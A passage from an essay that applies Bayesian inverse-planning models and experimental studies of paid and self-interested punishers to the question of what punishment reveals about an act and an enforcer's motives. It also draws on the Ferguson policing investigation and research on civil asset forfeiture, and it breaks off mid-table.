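Without the justice term, an observer could not learn about the act from the punishment. An enforcer who cares about proportionality will respond mildly to minor acts and harshly to serious ones, so an observer can infer from the response how serious the act was. An enforcer who does not care about it will respond in much the same way to both. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) used a general "social good", such as deterrence, in place of the justice term, and the observers in its model drew conclusions only about the punisher's motives.

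The model defines proportionality by way of harshness, which is negative if a response is too lenient, zero if it is proportionate and positive if it is too harsh:

harshness(p) = η_w × wrongness − η_t × U_target(p) + h₀

U_justice equals harshness when the response is too lenient and −γ × harshness when it is too harsh. It is therefore highest when harshness is zero and falls on either side. The constant γ sets how much excessive harshness counts relative to leniency.

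The harshness formula subtracts U_target, which is negative, so a more painful punishment counts as harsher. It adds wrongness multiplied by η_w, a fitted slope. Radkani and colleagues asked participants how harsh each response was, and used a regression to find how these ratings varied with wrongness and with harm to the target. A year in prison seems less harsh for an assault than for littering, so η_w must be negative for the formula to agree with the researchers' description of it. If both slopes were positive, the model would treat the punishment of serious acts as especially excessive.

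Observers do not expect enforcers to always pick the best option, so the model uses the softmax rule, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(β × U_total). If β is zero, the enforcer chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably he chooses the response with the highest U_total.

The observer then reasons backwards from the response. She starts with a belief about the wrongness of the act and about each of the three weights, and she may be confident of some of these beliefs and unsure of others. Bayes' theorem revises all four together:

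P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self) × P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self)

For every combination of an act and an enforcer, she estimates how likely that enforcer would be to respond to that act in the way she observed. Combinations that made the response likely become more credible. A just enforcer would probably punish a serious act harshly, but a hostile enforcer would probably punish a trivial one just as harshly, so her earlier beliefs determine which explanation she favours.

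### A small version with numbers

A simplified version of the model can be worked by hand. Suppose an enforcer can do nothing, punish mildly or punish harshly. These options harm the target by 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The act is either minor, with a wrongness of 0.2, or serious, with 0.8. Justice utility is minus the gap between the harm and the wrongness. The enforcer is either just, with a justice weight of 0.9, or indifferent, with 0.1. He has nothing to gain and no feelings about the target, and β is 5.

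If a just enforcer punishes a serious act harshly, the gap is 0.2, so the response scores exp(−5 × 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.41. Mild punishment leaves a gap of 0.3 and scores 0.26. Doing nothing leaves a gap of 0.8 and scores 0.03. Dividing each score by the sum of the three gives the probabilities in the first row of the table, and the other rows follow in the same way.

| Enforcer and act | Does nothing | Punishes mildly | Punishes harshly |
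|---|---|---|---|
| Just, serious act | 0.039 | 0.374 | 0.587 |
| Just, minor act | 0.587 | 0.374 | 0.039 |
| Indifferent, serious act | 0.275 | 0.353 | 0.371 |
| Indifferent, minor act | 0.371 | 0.353 | 0.275 |

A just enforcer is about 15 times as likely to punish harshly if the act is serious as if it is minor. For an indifferent enforcer the ratio is only 1.35. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the act is serious would raise it to 0.94 after seeing a harsh punishment if she knew the enforcer was just, but only to 0.57 if she knew he was indifferent.

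An observer may instead be certain that the act is minor but undecided about the enforcer. An indifferent enforcer is seven times as likely as a just one to punish a minor act harshly, so after a harsh punishment she lowers the probability that the enforcer is just from 0.5 to about 0.13. An observer who is certain that the act is serious would raise that probability, but only to 0.61, since an indifferent enforcer often punishes serious acts harshly too. If the enforcer had done nothing about the serious act, she would have lowered it to 0.13. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), a smaller study that introduced the proportionality term, found the same asymmetry in people's judgments. Participants changed their minds most about an enforcer who left a very harmful act unpunished, and only a little about one who punished it.

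An observer who is undecided about both the act and the enforcer ends up with a probability of 0.75 that the act is serious. Her probability that the enforcer is just falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. But her two beliefs now depend on each other. If she later learns that the act was minor, that probability will drop to 0.13, and if she learns that it was serious, it will rise to 0.61. In the town square, laboratory tests showing that the carts' food is clean would count against the council as well as the ban.

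Giving the just enforcer the most extreme weights the model allows adds bias. If he is the target's friend, a harsh punishment favours "serious" by 53 to 1. If he is the target's enemy, it favours "serious" by only 4 to 1, because he would have been tempted to punish harshly anyway. Doing nothing favours "minor" by 53 to 1 if he is an enemy and by 4 to 1 if he is a friend.

A financial interest weakens the evidence from a harsh fine, as hostility does. Suppose that a just council also gives its own interests a weight of 1, and gains half a unit for every unit of harm it does to the target. Its harsh fine then favours "serious" by 4 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 for a council with nothing to gain.

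### What people learned about "daxing"

To find out whether people reason like this, Radkani and colleagues needed acts that nobody already had an opinion about. They wrote six scenarios set in imaginary societies. In one, Paji finds Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the enforcer was. They gave these ratings before they knew the enforcer's response, and again for each of the three possible responses. They could also answer that they didn't know.

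In the first study, 358 people read all six scenarios, which differed in their background information. One scenario described the enforcer as caring about justice and another as not particularly caring about it. Three described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong or not wrong, by saying how harmful and common it was. The last gave neither kind of information.

When the enforcer cared about justice, participants rated punished acts 1.28 points more wrong than unpunished ones, and harshly punished acts 0.61 points more wrong than mildly punished ones. When he did not particularly care, the difference between punished and unpunished acts was 0.59 points smaller. Radkani and colleagues write that in this case "punishment failed to communicate wrongness", but going by their figures, it still seems to have communicated a little over half as much as when he cared. This contrast is weaker than the one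 in the small version above, perhaps because people assume that even an enforcer who doesn't particularly care about justice cares somewhat.

Participants in the 2023 study were also more likely to say that they did not know how wrong the act was when the enforcer was unjust, with odds about seven times as high as when the enforcer was just. This response is sensible because an enforcer's indifference to justice is an undercutting defeater.

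Beliefs about the act had an even larger effect on judgments of the enforcer. If participants knew the act was wrong, they rated an enforcer who punished it 2.22 points higher for justice than one who did nothing. If they knew it was not wrong, they rated an enforcer who punished it about 1.5 points lower than one who did nothing. They also thought an enforcer who punished a harmless act was biased against the target, and one who ignored a wrong act was biased in the target's favour.

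The researchers fitted the model's constants to five of the scenarios, predicted the results of the sixth, and repeated this until they had predicted all six. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in belief was 0.93 for wrongness, 0.96 for bias and 0.76 for justice. For selfishness it was only 0.32, but the enforcers in this study had nothing to gain or lose by punishing, so there was little change to predict.

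### Allies and competitors

The second study, with 535 people, varied whether the enforcer and the target were allies, competitors or neither. The researchers combined these relationships with three background conditions, in which people were told that the act was wrong, that the enforcer cared about justice, or nothing further.

When participants did not already know how wrong the act was, they learned more from punishment by an ally and restraint by a competitor, the responses that went against the relationship. The effect was modest, fairly clear when they had no other information about the enforcer (β = 0.27, P = 0.003) and borderline when they knew that he cared about justice (β = 0.18, P = 0.057). The ratios of 53 and 4 in the small version come from an enforcer whose bias is extreme and known for certain, whereas participants knew only that two strangers were allies or competitors.

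They judged motives similarly. Punishing an ally raised an enforcer's reputation for justice more than punishing a competitor did. For the same reason, a fine on a councillor's brother for his cart would be better evidence about whether such carts are wrong, and about the council's motives, than the usual fine on a recent migrant.

### When the enforcer stands to gain

The third study is the closest to the case of a council that keeps the fines it collects. Its 361 participants read about acts that were either wrong or not wrong. Punishing left the enforcer better off, worse off or unaffected, while doing nothing never had consequences for him.

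The enforcer's gain or loss made no detectable difference to how wrong participants thought the act was (β = −0.007, P = 0.89). This is only weak evidence against the idea that people discount a sanction when the enforcer profits from it, because punishment of any kind moved ratings of wrongness by only 0.17 points, which left little effect to discount. Every scenario had told participants how harmful and how common the act was, so they had firm views of it before the enforcer did anything.

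The small version of the model gives the same result for an observer with firm views. Suppose she thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the act is serious. A harsh punishment raises this to about 1.5 per cent if it comes from a just council with nothing to gain, and to about 0.4 per cent if it comes from the council that profits. The first council's punishment is much stronger evidence, but the difference would be too small to see on a seven-point scale. The result therefore leaves open whether people who are *unsure* about an act learn less from an enforcer who profits. Experiments that pay people to punish provide more evidence about how observers treat such enforcers.

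The enforcer's interests did affect how participants judged his character. They rated him 0.58 points less selfish for each step from a choice that benefited him, to a neutral one, to one that went against his interests. They also thought him slightly more just when his choice went against his interests, whatever the choice was. The model did not predict this effect, or that people would call an enforcer more selfish simply because his response was unjust. The researchers suggest that a better model would link selfishness and justice more directly, as people apparently do. Participants also did not always believe the scenarios' descriptions of what the enforcer stood to gain or lose.

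Radkani and colleagues compared their model with simpler ones that use a separate linear formula for each judgment. One set of simpler models used only the harm to the target as input, and another also used the enforcer's gain or loss. The researchers fitted every model to the first study, then used the fitted models, unchanged, to predict the results of the other two. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual changes in belief.

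| Judgment | Inverse planning | Harm only | Harm and enforcer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Justice motive | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Inverse planning did best on all four when predicting new people's judgments in new situations without refitting, which is a demanding test. Its advantage was largest for the justice motive. The same harsh punishment makes an enforcer look just if the act was wrong and unjust if it was not, which a formula based on harm alone cannot represent. In the first study, inverse planning still did better when the researchers also gave the rival formulas people's prior beliefs about whatever each formula was predicting.

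However, each data point in these correlations is the mean judgment of a whole group about one response in one scenario, and a group's average can follow Bayes' theorem even if few of its members do. The rival formulas also did not let beliefs about the act affect what a punishment implied about the enforcer, or beliefs about the enforcer affect what it implied about the act. Their failure is good evidence that people combine the two kinds of belief, but weaker evidence that they do so by anything like the model's calculation, because a cruder rule that combined them might have predicted the judgments almost as well.

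### Real acts and real money

All the participants in these studies were English-speaking adults in the United States, and none had a stake in whether Tudo kept his jats. People who have broken a rule themselves, or who care about the act being punished, might reason differently.

*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* used a more familiar act. In its first experiment, 528 people read about a man named John whom the local police had penalised for protesting, and the researchers varied whether readers would morally agree with what he had done. People saw the punisher as less legitimate when they agreed with the punished act. This is what the model predicts for observers who already have a firm view of an act, since they keep that view and think less of the enforcer.

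Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026), in *Severity over source*, studied the targets of punishment in an experiment in Germany with real money. One player could take up to 15 points from another. Either the victim or a bystander might then find out, and could give up their own points to take away three times as many from the thief. The 174 players who stole and were punished then rated the punisher's motives. The harsher the punishment, the more they thought the punisher wanted to hurt them (a standardised coefficient of 0.64) or was acting out of self-interest (0.37). Whether the punisher was the victim or a bystander mostly made little difference.

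If these thieves judged punishment by its proportion to the act, a harsh punishment should have seemed less hostile to those who had stolen more. The results leaned slightly that way, but not enough to rule out chance. Most of the thieves took a large share of what they could, yet they rated their own behaviour as only mildly immoral, with an average of 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. On the inverse planning model, people who think they have done little wrong should read harsh punishment as hostility, much as Saxe's toddler might. But the punishers chose how severe to be, so the experiment cannot show that severity itself caused the suspicion.

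### Wrong in whose view?

The beliefs about wrongness that the researchers measured may not concern justified norms. In the 2023 study, the question was how morally wrong the act was "in this society". Someone could answer that running away was very wrong in a slave-holding society and mean only that its members condemned it. Perhaps some participants were reporting what they took the local norm to be, while others were judging whether daxing was really wrong. They knew almost nothing else about the society, so they had little reason to separate the two.

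Even if an observer asks about real wrongness and reasons perfectly, her conclusions depend on the beliefs she starts with. Radkani and colleagues say that these beliefs need not be true, and that the observer's picture of how enforcers choose need not be correct either. Suppose a slave-owner was sure that the local judges were just. Under the model, he would become more confident that running away was seriously wrong whenever they punished a runaway harshly. His conclusion would be false even though his reasoning followed Bayes' theorem. In a fourth study, the researchers also found that further punishments do not reliably bring together people who begin with opposed beliefs.

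The model also assumes that no enforcer prefers to punish acts that are right. The lowest possible justice weight is zero, so punishment may be no evidence that an act is wrong, but it can never be evidence that the act is right. Participants' answers fitted this assumption, since punishment never made them think better of an act. But they had no reason to suspect an enforcer of this preference, as someone would who saw a manager dismiss an employee for accusing him of theft. Radkani and colleagues acknowledge that their model would need an addition to cover such suspicions.

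The model also omits other aims, such as deterrence. An enforcer who wants to deter an offence that he rarely detects might punish it more harshly than it deserves, without being biased or selfish. Observers who considered only the model's three motives would misjudge him.

The model's observers also don't consider that the enforcer might be thinking about them. The 2022 model includes punishers who care how they look. A punisher who wants to seem unselfish becomes *more* likely to punish as the sacrifice required of her grows, because a larger sacrifice makes a better impression. This fits an experiment by Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, in which bystanders were more willing to pay to punish an unfair player when watched by someone who would later decide whether to trust them with money. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* uses simulations to extend the idea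 to authorities who punish to shape the public's moral beliefs or improve their own image. An onlooker who admired a council for making a sacrifice to enforce a rule would need to ask whether the council had expected her admiration.

A machine that used the same calculation could treat a shot fired to get at food differently from a shot fired in disapproval, which the classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues built could not do. But Radkani and colleagues took the model's inputs from their participants, who rated how much each punishment hurt, what the enforcer stood to gain, and what they believed about the act and the enforcer beforehand. They also fitted the constants that define a proportionate punishment to participants' ratings of what was too harsh or too lenient. With these inputs and constants, a machine could predict what people like these participants would conclude from a punishment.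 To find out whether they were right about the act, it would need evidence that did not come from their opinions of it.

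## Who gains from enforcement and who pays for it

Enforcers rarely admit to a selfish motive, but an onlooker can often find out who gains from a sanction and who pays for it. In the town with the food carts, the council's accounts would show where the fines go and what the inspectors cost.

When the council stood to profit, its fines were weak evidence and its restraint was strong evidence. Enforcement that leaves the enforcer worse off has the opposite effect. Suppose a disinterested council has to pay for each prosecution from a tight budget, and so fines half as often as it otherwise would, with probability 0.4 if the ban is justified and 0.1 if it is not. A fine still counts 4 to 1 in favour of the ban, but the absence of a fine now counts only 1.5 to 1 against it, because the council may be saving money. Likewise, if a junior could lose her job for objecting to a manager, her silence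 is hardly evidence that managers may take credit for other people's work.

The target's loss matters partly because some targets can retaliate against the enforcer. A council that fines the owner of the largest hotel in town risks a lawsuit and a hostile campaign at the next election. It risks very little by fining a recent migrant who cannot vote, so that fine is weaker evidence that the council believes in the rule.

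Enforcement can also cost third parties money, or make them some. If a national grant pays the inspectors, strict enforcement may be expensive for taxpayers without being any sacrifice for the council. Residents who never sell food, meanwhile, may pay lower taxes because the cart sellers' fines help to fund the town. Their approval of the ban then has the same weakness as the council's, even if thousands of them share it. (A heavy burden on one group may also be a reason to object to a rule, which is a separate matter from what the burden does to the evidence.)

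### Paying people to punish

Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, tested whether observers take an enforcer's profit into account. The experiment used a sender-receiver game, in which the sender has information that the receiver lacks and can tell the truth about it or lie. Observers who saw the sender punished had to judge from the punishment whether the sender had lied. When people knew that enforcers could make money by punishing, they stopped treating punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and punishment lost much of its influence on behaviour. Radkani and colleagues did not find that observers discounted punishment in this way, but their participants already knew a good deal about the act, whereas Xiao's observers had to rely on the punishment.

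Ignoring profitable punishment altogether would usually be a mistake, as the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in a 2011 exchange beneath Xiao's online summary of the work. Punishment can carry some information about norm-breaking even if the two aren't perfectly correlated. Xiao agreed that in reality the correlation is usually imperfect.

A later set of experiments, reported in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), shows how much information punishment can still convey when the punisher profits from it. One player received $20 to keep or to split equally with a second player. A third player could then destroy $5 or $10 of the first player's money. In one experiment, 668 people played 12 rounds, and in some rounds the punisher earned 5 cents for each punishment. The first player knew whether the punisher was earning a bonus, but not how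 large it was.

Paid punishers punished every group at a higher rate than unpaid punishers did. The table gives their punishment rates and the likelihood ratios those rates imply for an observer who sees only whether the punisher acted.

| Punisher | Punished players who kept everything | Punished players who shared | What a punishment shows | What restraint shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 51% | 8% | 6.4 to 1 that the player was selfish | 1.9 to 1 that the player shared |
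| Paid | 72% | 23% | 3.1 to 1 that the player was selfish | 2.8 to 1 that the player shared |

An observer who began undecided should become 86 per cent sure that the player had been selfish after seeing an unpaid punishment, and 76 per cent sure after seeing a paid one. Payment roughly halved the sanction's strength as evidence, but it made restraint more informative. These real punishers therefore differed in the same way as the two imaginary councils. The ratios concern only what a player did, not whether people ought to split the money.

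Payment also made people less generous. In a single-round version with 950 players, about 58 per cent shared when there was no punisher, 59 per cent when there was an unpaid one and 49 per cent when there was a paid one. In the 12-round game, sharing fell as soon as paid punishers arrived, before they had punished anyone. Alam and Rai then ran eight rounds in which the computer always punished players who kept the money and never punished those who shared, so everyone finished each round with $10 whether or not they shared. Sharing rose under both kinds of punisher but remained lower under paid ones.

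Players may have shared less when punishers were paid because they drew a different conclusion about what was right, or because they expected the punisher to take their money whatever they did. The second explanation seems to account for much of the effect. When the researchers changed the rules so that punishers could act only against players who kept everything, the difference between paid and unpaid punishers almost disappeared. But beliefs about norms may also have shifted. Of 403 people who imagined playing, 72 per cent of those with a paid punisher thought the game was about maximising earnings, compared with 53 per cent of those with an unpaid one. Alam and Rai acknowledge that they have not separated the two explanations.

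People who could not be punished were less wary of paid punishers. In another experiment, 398 people imagined playing with one, either dividing the money or hoping to receive some. Dividers gave the punisher an average trust rating of 2.52, and receivers gave 2.89. Receivers were also more likely to say that punishing unfair offers mattered more than sparing fair ones, by 34 per cent to 21. The difference in trust is small, but receivers made the same misjudgement with money at stake. When 399 receivers were told to earn as much as possible and could choose a punisher, 42.5 per cent picked a paid one, making it a more common choice than either an unpaid one or none. They could expect to earn $4.87 with a paid punisher and $5.84 with none.

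In the town, residents who never sell food may trust the council's fines more than the cart sellers do, without knowing anything the sellers don't. The sellers aren't neutral either, since they want to keep selling.

### Enforcers who gain from obedience

A council that keeps its fines profits from violations of the rule, while the shopkeepers around the square profit when people obey it. In *The motive matters*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2024) studied an enforcer who, like the shopkeepers, profits when people obey. The figures given here, including the sample of 883 people in the United Kingdom, come from an earlier version, *Norm-Signalling Punishment* (2022).

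Participants played in groups of three. An agent chose between a communal project, which paid everyone equally, and an exclusive project, which paid the agent and one other player more and left the remaining player with less. Before the agent chose, an enforcer could attach a £2 fee to the exclusive project that both players who profited from the project would have to pay. In one version of the game, the exclusive project left out the enforcer, so the fee was self-serving, and in the other it left out a bystander.

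| Project | Agent | Enforcer and bystander, self-serving version | Enforcer and bystander, other-regarding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal | £8 | £8 and £8 | £8 and £8 |
| Exclusive, no fee | £12 | £6 and £12 | £12 and £6 |
| Exclusive, with fee | £10 | £6 and £10 | £10 and £6 |

The agent's own payoffs are the same in both versions, and the exclusive project always pays the agent more. If agents cared only about their own money, the fee would never change their choice.

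Before assigning roles, the researchers asked future bystanders to rate how appropriate each project was on a scale from 1 to 5. They also paid these participants for correctly guessing the most common rating among earlier participants. The guesses measure the *injunctive norm*, meaning what people think others approve of. The stigma of the exclusive project is the gap between the two projects' ratings. A self-serving fee reduced this stigma from 1.76 to 0.62 points, while an other-regarding fee increased it from 1.11 to 1.41.

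Agents' choices followed a similar pattern. An other-regarding fee raised the share choosing the communal project from 38.5 to 55.4 per cent, while a self-serving fee left it at about 47 per cent. Some agents defied the enforcer, choosing the communal project when there was no fee and the exclusive one when there was. They made up 13.4 per cent of agents (about 19 people) in the self-serving version and 4.1 per cent (about 6) in the other-regarding version.

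An undercutting defeater cannot explain all of this, because the exclusive project's rating on the injunctive measure rose with the fee, from 2.59 to 3.34. If the enforcer's interest had only deprived the fee of its value as evidence, the rating should have stayed the same. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that people may see the selfish choice as fair retaliation against an enforcer who is trying to coerce the agent. If so, the fee changed the act people were judging, from taking more than an equal share to taking it from someone who had just threatened the agent.

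The two versions also differ in what punishing costs. In the other-regarding version the enforcer pays the fee too, and gives up a further £2 if it persuades the agent to choose the communal project. The stronger message might therefore come from the enforcer's sacrifice as well as from concern for someone else. The 2024 paper by Nosenzo and colleagues gives this some support, as it found that the message was somewhat weaker when punishing cost the enforcer less.

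### What an enforcer's sacrifice shows

In 2016 the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that people who accept a loss to punish a wrong done to someone else are signalling that they can be trusted. The idea depends on trustworthy people losing less by punishing. Suppose being chosen as a partner is worth 5 units. A trustworthy person loses a net 3 units by punishing, because she deals with the same people for years and recovers some of the loss when they treat her and her friends better. Someone who plans to cheat his partner and move on loses 7. Only the trustworthy person gains overall by punishing, so observers have reason to trust whoever does it.

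Observers seem to treat punishment as a sign of trustworthiness, but only up to a point. In *Why we don't always punish*, a 2019 study, people choosing a partner for a game of trust were more willing to pick someone who had punished on another person's behalf than someone who had punished as the victim. But 82 per cent preferred bystanders who had compensated the victim instead. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani found that people punished more when watched, but that helping was the clearer signal. According to Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, punishing without checking the personal cost earned people no extra trust.

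One reason for this caution is that people who visibly give something up to punish may not be sacrificing much. *Both Loved and Feared* (2014) points out that some people lose less by punishing. A strong or senior person, for instance, has less to fear from retaliation. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* goes further and argues that people punish on behalf of strangers because their minds treat this as a way to deter attacks on themselves. Psychologists have not settled the matter, and *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) takes the opposite side.

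Even if the enforcer's sacrifice is real, it only shows that the enforcer is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Parents who cut off a daughter for marrying outside their religion may give up more than any council will. In the games Abbink and colleagues ran, players paid their own money to punish people who were doing what was best for the group.

A short calculation shows how far a sacrifice can take an observer. Suppose that a fine depends on whether the rule is justified only through what the enforcer believes. Then

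P(justified | fine) = P(justified | he believes in it) × P(he believes in it | fine) + P(justified | he doesn't) × P(he doesn't | fine)

Suppose 80 per cent of the rules an enforcer believes in are justified, and 20 per cent of those he doesn't believe in. If he profits from imposing a fine, an observer may be only 60 per cent sure that he believes in the rule, so the probability that it is justified is 0.56. If he loses a lot by imposing it, she may be 95 per cent sure, and the probability rises to 0.77. It can't exceed 0.80 however much he sacrifices, because only 80 per cent of the rules he believes in are justified. To raise that limit, the observer needs evidence that he is good at telling which rules are justified.

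### Ferguson, Missouri

Ferguson, a city near St. Louis, had about 21,000 residents, two-thirds of them Black. In August 2014 a police officer there shot and killed Michael Brown, an 18-year-old Black man, and the Department of Justice began investigating the police department the following month. Its *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) concluded that the city's need for revenue shaped how it enforced the law more than public safety did.

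Court fines and fees brought in $1.38 million in the 2010 fiscal year and $2.46 million in 2013. For 2015, the city budgeted for $3.09 million, nearly a quarter of its general fund. The finance director wrote to the police chief in 2010 that unless "ticket writing ramps up significantly", it would be hard to collect much more the next year. Supervisors posted lists of how many tickets each officer had written, and one officer was told in an evaluation to average 28 a month. When the chief reported that court revenue for 2012 had passed $2 million for the first time, the city manager replied, "Awesome! Thanks!" The officials were writing to one another and had no reason to make their motives sound worse than they were, so the emails are unusually good evidence of what they wanted.

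The fines were also high. Parking offences cost $102 in Ferguson and generally between $5 and $100 nearby. The fine for long grass was between $77 and $102, while one neighbouring city charged as little as $5. People who missed a payment or a court date faced arrest and further charges. One woman parked illegally once in 2007 and was fined $151 plus fees. By the end of 2014 she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541.

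Black people made up 67 per cent of the population but received 90 per cent of the citations and accounted for 93 per cent of the arrests between 2012 and 2014. The disparity was as large for offences that depended most on an officer's judgement, such as "Manner of Walking in Roadway", where 95 per cent of the charges were against Black people. Money alone would not explain this pattern. The Department of Justice also found racist emails among police and court supervisors, and concluded that intentional discrimination was partly responsible.

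The rules against speeding, illegal parking or long grass may still have been justified, but the investigation undercuts any argument for them from the number or size of the fines. The city issued nearly 50 per cent more citations in the last year of a four-year period than in the first, while charges for assault, theft and drunk driving stayed roughly level. Anyone who took the extra tickets as a sign that conduct had worsened, or that the rules had become more important, would have been mistaken, because the increase reflected the city's budget. The case for a speed limit needs other evidence, such as crash records.

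An observer could still learn something from particular fines. A radar reading doesn't depend on what the officer wants, although the officer chooses where to point the device. Black drivers received 72 per cent of the speeding tickets based on radar or laser, and 80 per cent of those based on other or unspecified methods, including an officer's own estimate. After controlling for other factors, the racial disparity was 48 per cent larger in the second group. A radar-based ticket was therefore decent evidence that the driver had been speeding, while one based on an officer's impression was worse evidence, particularly against a Black driver.

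The neighbouring cities' fines also bear on proportion. Many of these cities collected fines too, which gave them some reason to charge more than an offence deserved. When a city with that incentive charges only $5 for long grass, its low fine is better evidence that the offence is minor than Ferguson's high fine is that the offence is serious.

The most informative evidence came from people in Ferguson's government who spoke against its financial interest. A senior police officer asked why residents with broken headlights couldn't spend their limited money on repairs instead of a fine, since working headlights were what made the roads safer. The officer accepted the rule but objected to how the city enforced it. A council member accused the municipal judge of not listening to testimony and opposed reappointing him, even if a new judge brought in slightly less money. The judge, Ronald Brockmeyer,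 acknowledged that for most violations of the municipal code it was "probably a good idea to do away with jail time".

The tickets that officials cancelled for themselves and their friends are poor evidence about the rules, because favouritism is enough to explain them. Brockmeyer asked a prosecutor to dismiss a red-light ticket he had received in another city. The mayor asked for help with a parking ticket given to someone he knew from a day camp, but wrote that the man "shouldn't have left his car unattended there". The mayor apparently accepted the rule but still thought the man should not have to pay.

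Most residents couldn't have read these emails before the investigation. But the city's budgets showed how much it planned to collect in fines, and the state published yearly figures on the race of drivers Ferguson's police stopped. A careful observer could have begun giving the fines less weight as evidence that the rules were justified years earlier.

### Revenue and arrests across the United States

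Ferguson might have been an exception. To find out whether money affects policing more widely, Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok examined 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012 in *To Serve and Collect* (2019). They focused on civil asset forfeiture, which lets police seize property they suspect is connected to a crime, often without a conviction. In 31 of the states, local police could keep at least half of what they seized.

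The researchers asked whether local budget deficits affected arrests differently in states that let police keep what they seize than in other states. A deficit makes extra revenue more attractive, but only a department that can keep the money has much reason to pursue it. Comparing arrest rates alone would prove little, because the two groups of states differ in many other ways.

Whether police could keep the money they seized changed the effect of deficits on drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people, but not of white people. Drunk-driving arrests followed the same pattern, while prostitution arrests responded to the incentive among all three groups. Makowsky and colleagues describe arrests as rising with deficits where police can keep what they seize. But their estimates suggest that, as deficits grew, drug arrests of Black people stayed about level where police could keep the money and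 fell where they could not. A department short of money has fewer resources for making arrests, so the prospect of seizures may have sustained arrests that it would otherwise have cut.

The study cannot show how much of the racial difference came from prejudice. Makowsky and colleagues point out that revenue-seeking police could produce such a difference without being prejudiced. Officers can find people who sell drugs on the street more easily than those who sell to friends at home, and in their account Black sellers more often work in the street. Police may also expect more trouble from arresting students near a university than from arresting people in a poor neighbourhood, because the students' parents and the university have more influence. In both cases police target the people whose arrests take less effort or bring less trouble, even if those people are no more likely to have broken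 the law.

An observer should therefore discount some kinds of arrest more than others. Victims or their relatives report most burglaries and killings, which limits how many arrests police can make for them. Most drug deals go unreported, so the number of drug arrests depends much more on how hard officers look. Profit can distort sanctions more when the enforcer also chooses which violations to look for. In theoretical work cited by Makowsky and colleagues, Garoupa and Klerman also argue that a government seeking revenue will pursue minor offences too much and serious ones too little, since deterring a profitable crime would end the income from it.

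The Institute for Justice's *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue* examines equitable sharing, a federal programme that gives local police a share of forfeited property. It reports that forfeiture activity under the programme rose by about 9 per cent when local unemployment rose by one percentage point, but that departments that received more money did not solve more crimes. The institute campaigns against forfeiture, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though its figures are consistent with the larger study.

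Makowsky's proposal, published by the Hamilton Project (2019), would remove the profit for local enforcers by sending all revenue from fines and forfeitures to state governments. An onlooker would still have to check where the money ended up. As Makowsky and colleagues note, seized money often stays with local police even when state law sends it elsewhere, and departments can get around a strict state law by working with federal agencies. Redirecting the money would also not affect enforcers with other motives. In his exchange with Xiao, Mercier gave the example of a racist judge who takes satisfaction in sentencing Black defendants. A court's accounts would not reveal that motive.

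## The reasons enforcers give

The town council says it bans food carts to protect hygiene. An onlooker can treat this statement as a second observation, alongside the fines, and ask how much more likely the council would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. But the council wants people to believe the statement, and would probably make it even if the council were really after the money.

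Suppose a council that cares about hygiene would cite hygiene with probability 0.95, and a council that wants the money would cite it with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so an onlooker who thought the two motives equally likely would raise the probability of the hygiene motive from 0.5 to only 0.51. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a false one is no harder to make than a true one. An admission that the council needed the money is stronger evidence. It is probably true, because a council that cared only about hygiene would have no reason to make it.

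Even an insincere reason can be a good one. If the council says the carts have no running water, the onlooker can check, and a lack of running water is a reason to worry about the food whatever the council wants. If she discovers hygiene was a pretext, she should trust the council's judgement less, but she still has to consider the argument about the water.

### What gives a reason weight

A stated reason is better evidence of the speaker's motive when a false one is likely to get the speaker into trouble. The council might say, for example, that doctors traced 40 cases of food poisoning to the carts last year, which a reporter could check with the doctors. Suppose a council that cares about hygiene would make such a specific claim with probability 0.6, and a council that wants the money would risk it with probability 0.15. The claim then favours the hygiene motive by 4 to 1, even before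 anyone checks it. Offering only a vague remark about public health counts about 2 to 1 against the hygiene motive, because a sincere council would often have been more specific.

Who decides what to check also matters. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, ran an experiment in which an informed player sent a two-part message and only one part could be verified. Outcomes differed significantly depending on whether the sender or the receiver chose which part to verify. A council that picks which inspection reports to publish will presumably publish the ones that suit it.

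A reason also carries more weight when it commits the speaker in other cases. Hygiene is a reason to act against dirty food wherever people sell it, including in the shops whose owners asked for the ban. Once the council gives this reason, it must either annoy its allies by fining those shops when they are dirty or leave an exception that anyone can see.

### The consistency test

To test the council's reason, the onlooker needs cases in which a council that cared about hygiene would act differently from one that didn't. If hygiene is the reason, the council should fine shops that are as dirty as the carts and spare clean carts.

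If she considers three motives equally likely (hygiene, protecting the shopkeepers and raising money), the hygiene motive starts with a probability of 0.33. The table gives an assumed probability of a fine under each motive, and the probability of the hygiene motive after she sees what the council does.

| What the inspector finds | Fine if hygiene | Fine if protecting shops | Fine if raising money | Hygiene motive after a fine | Hygiene motive after no fine |
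|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty cart | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
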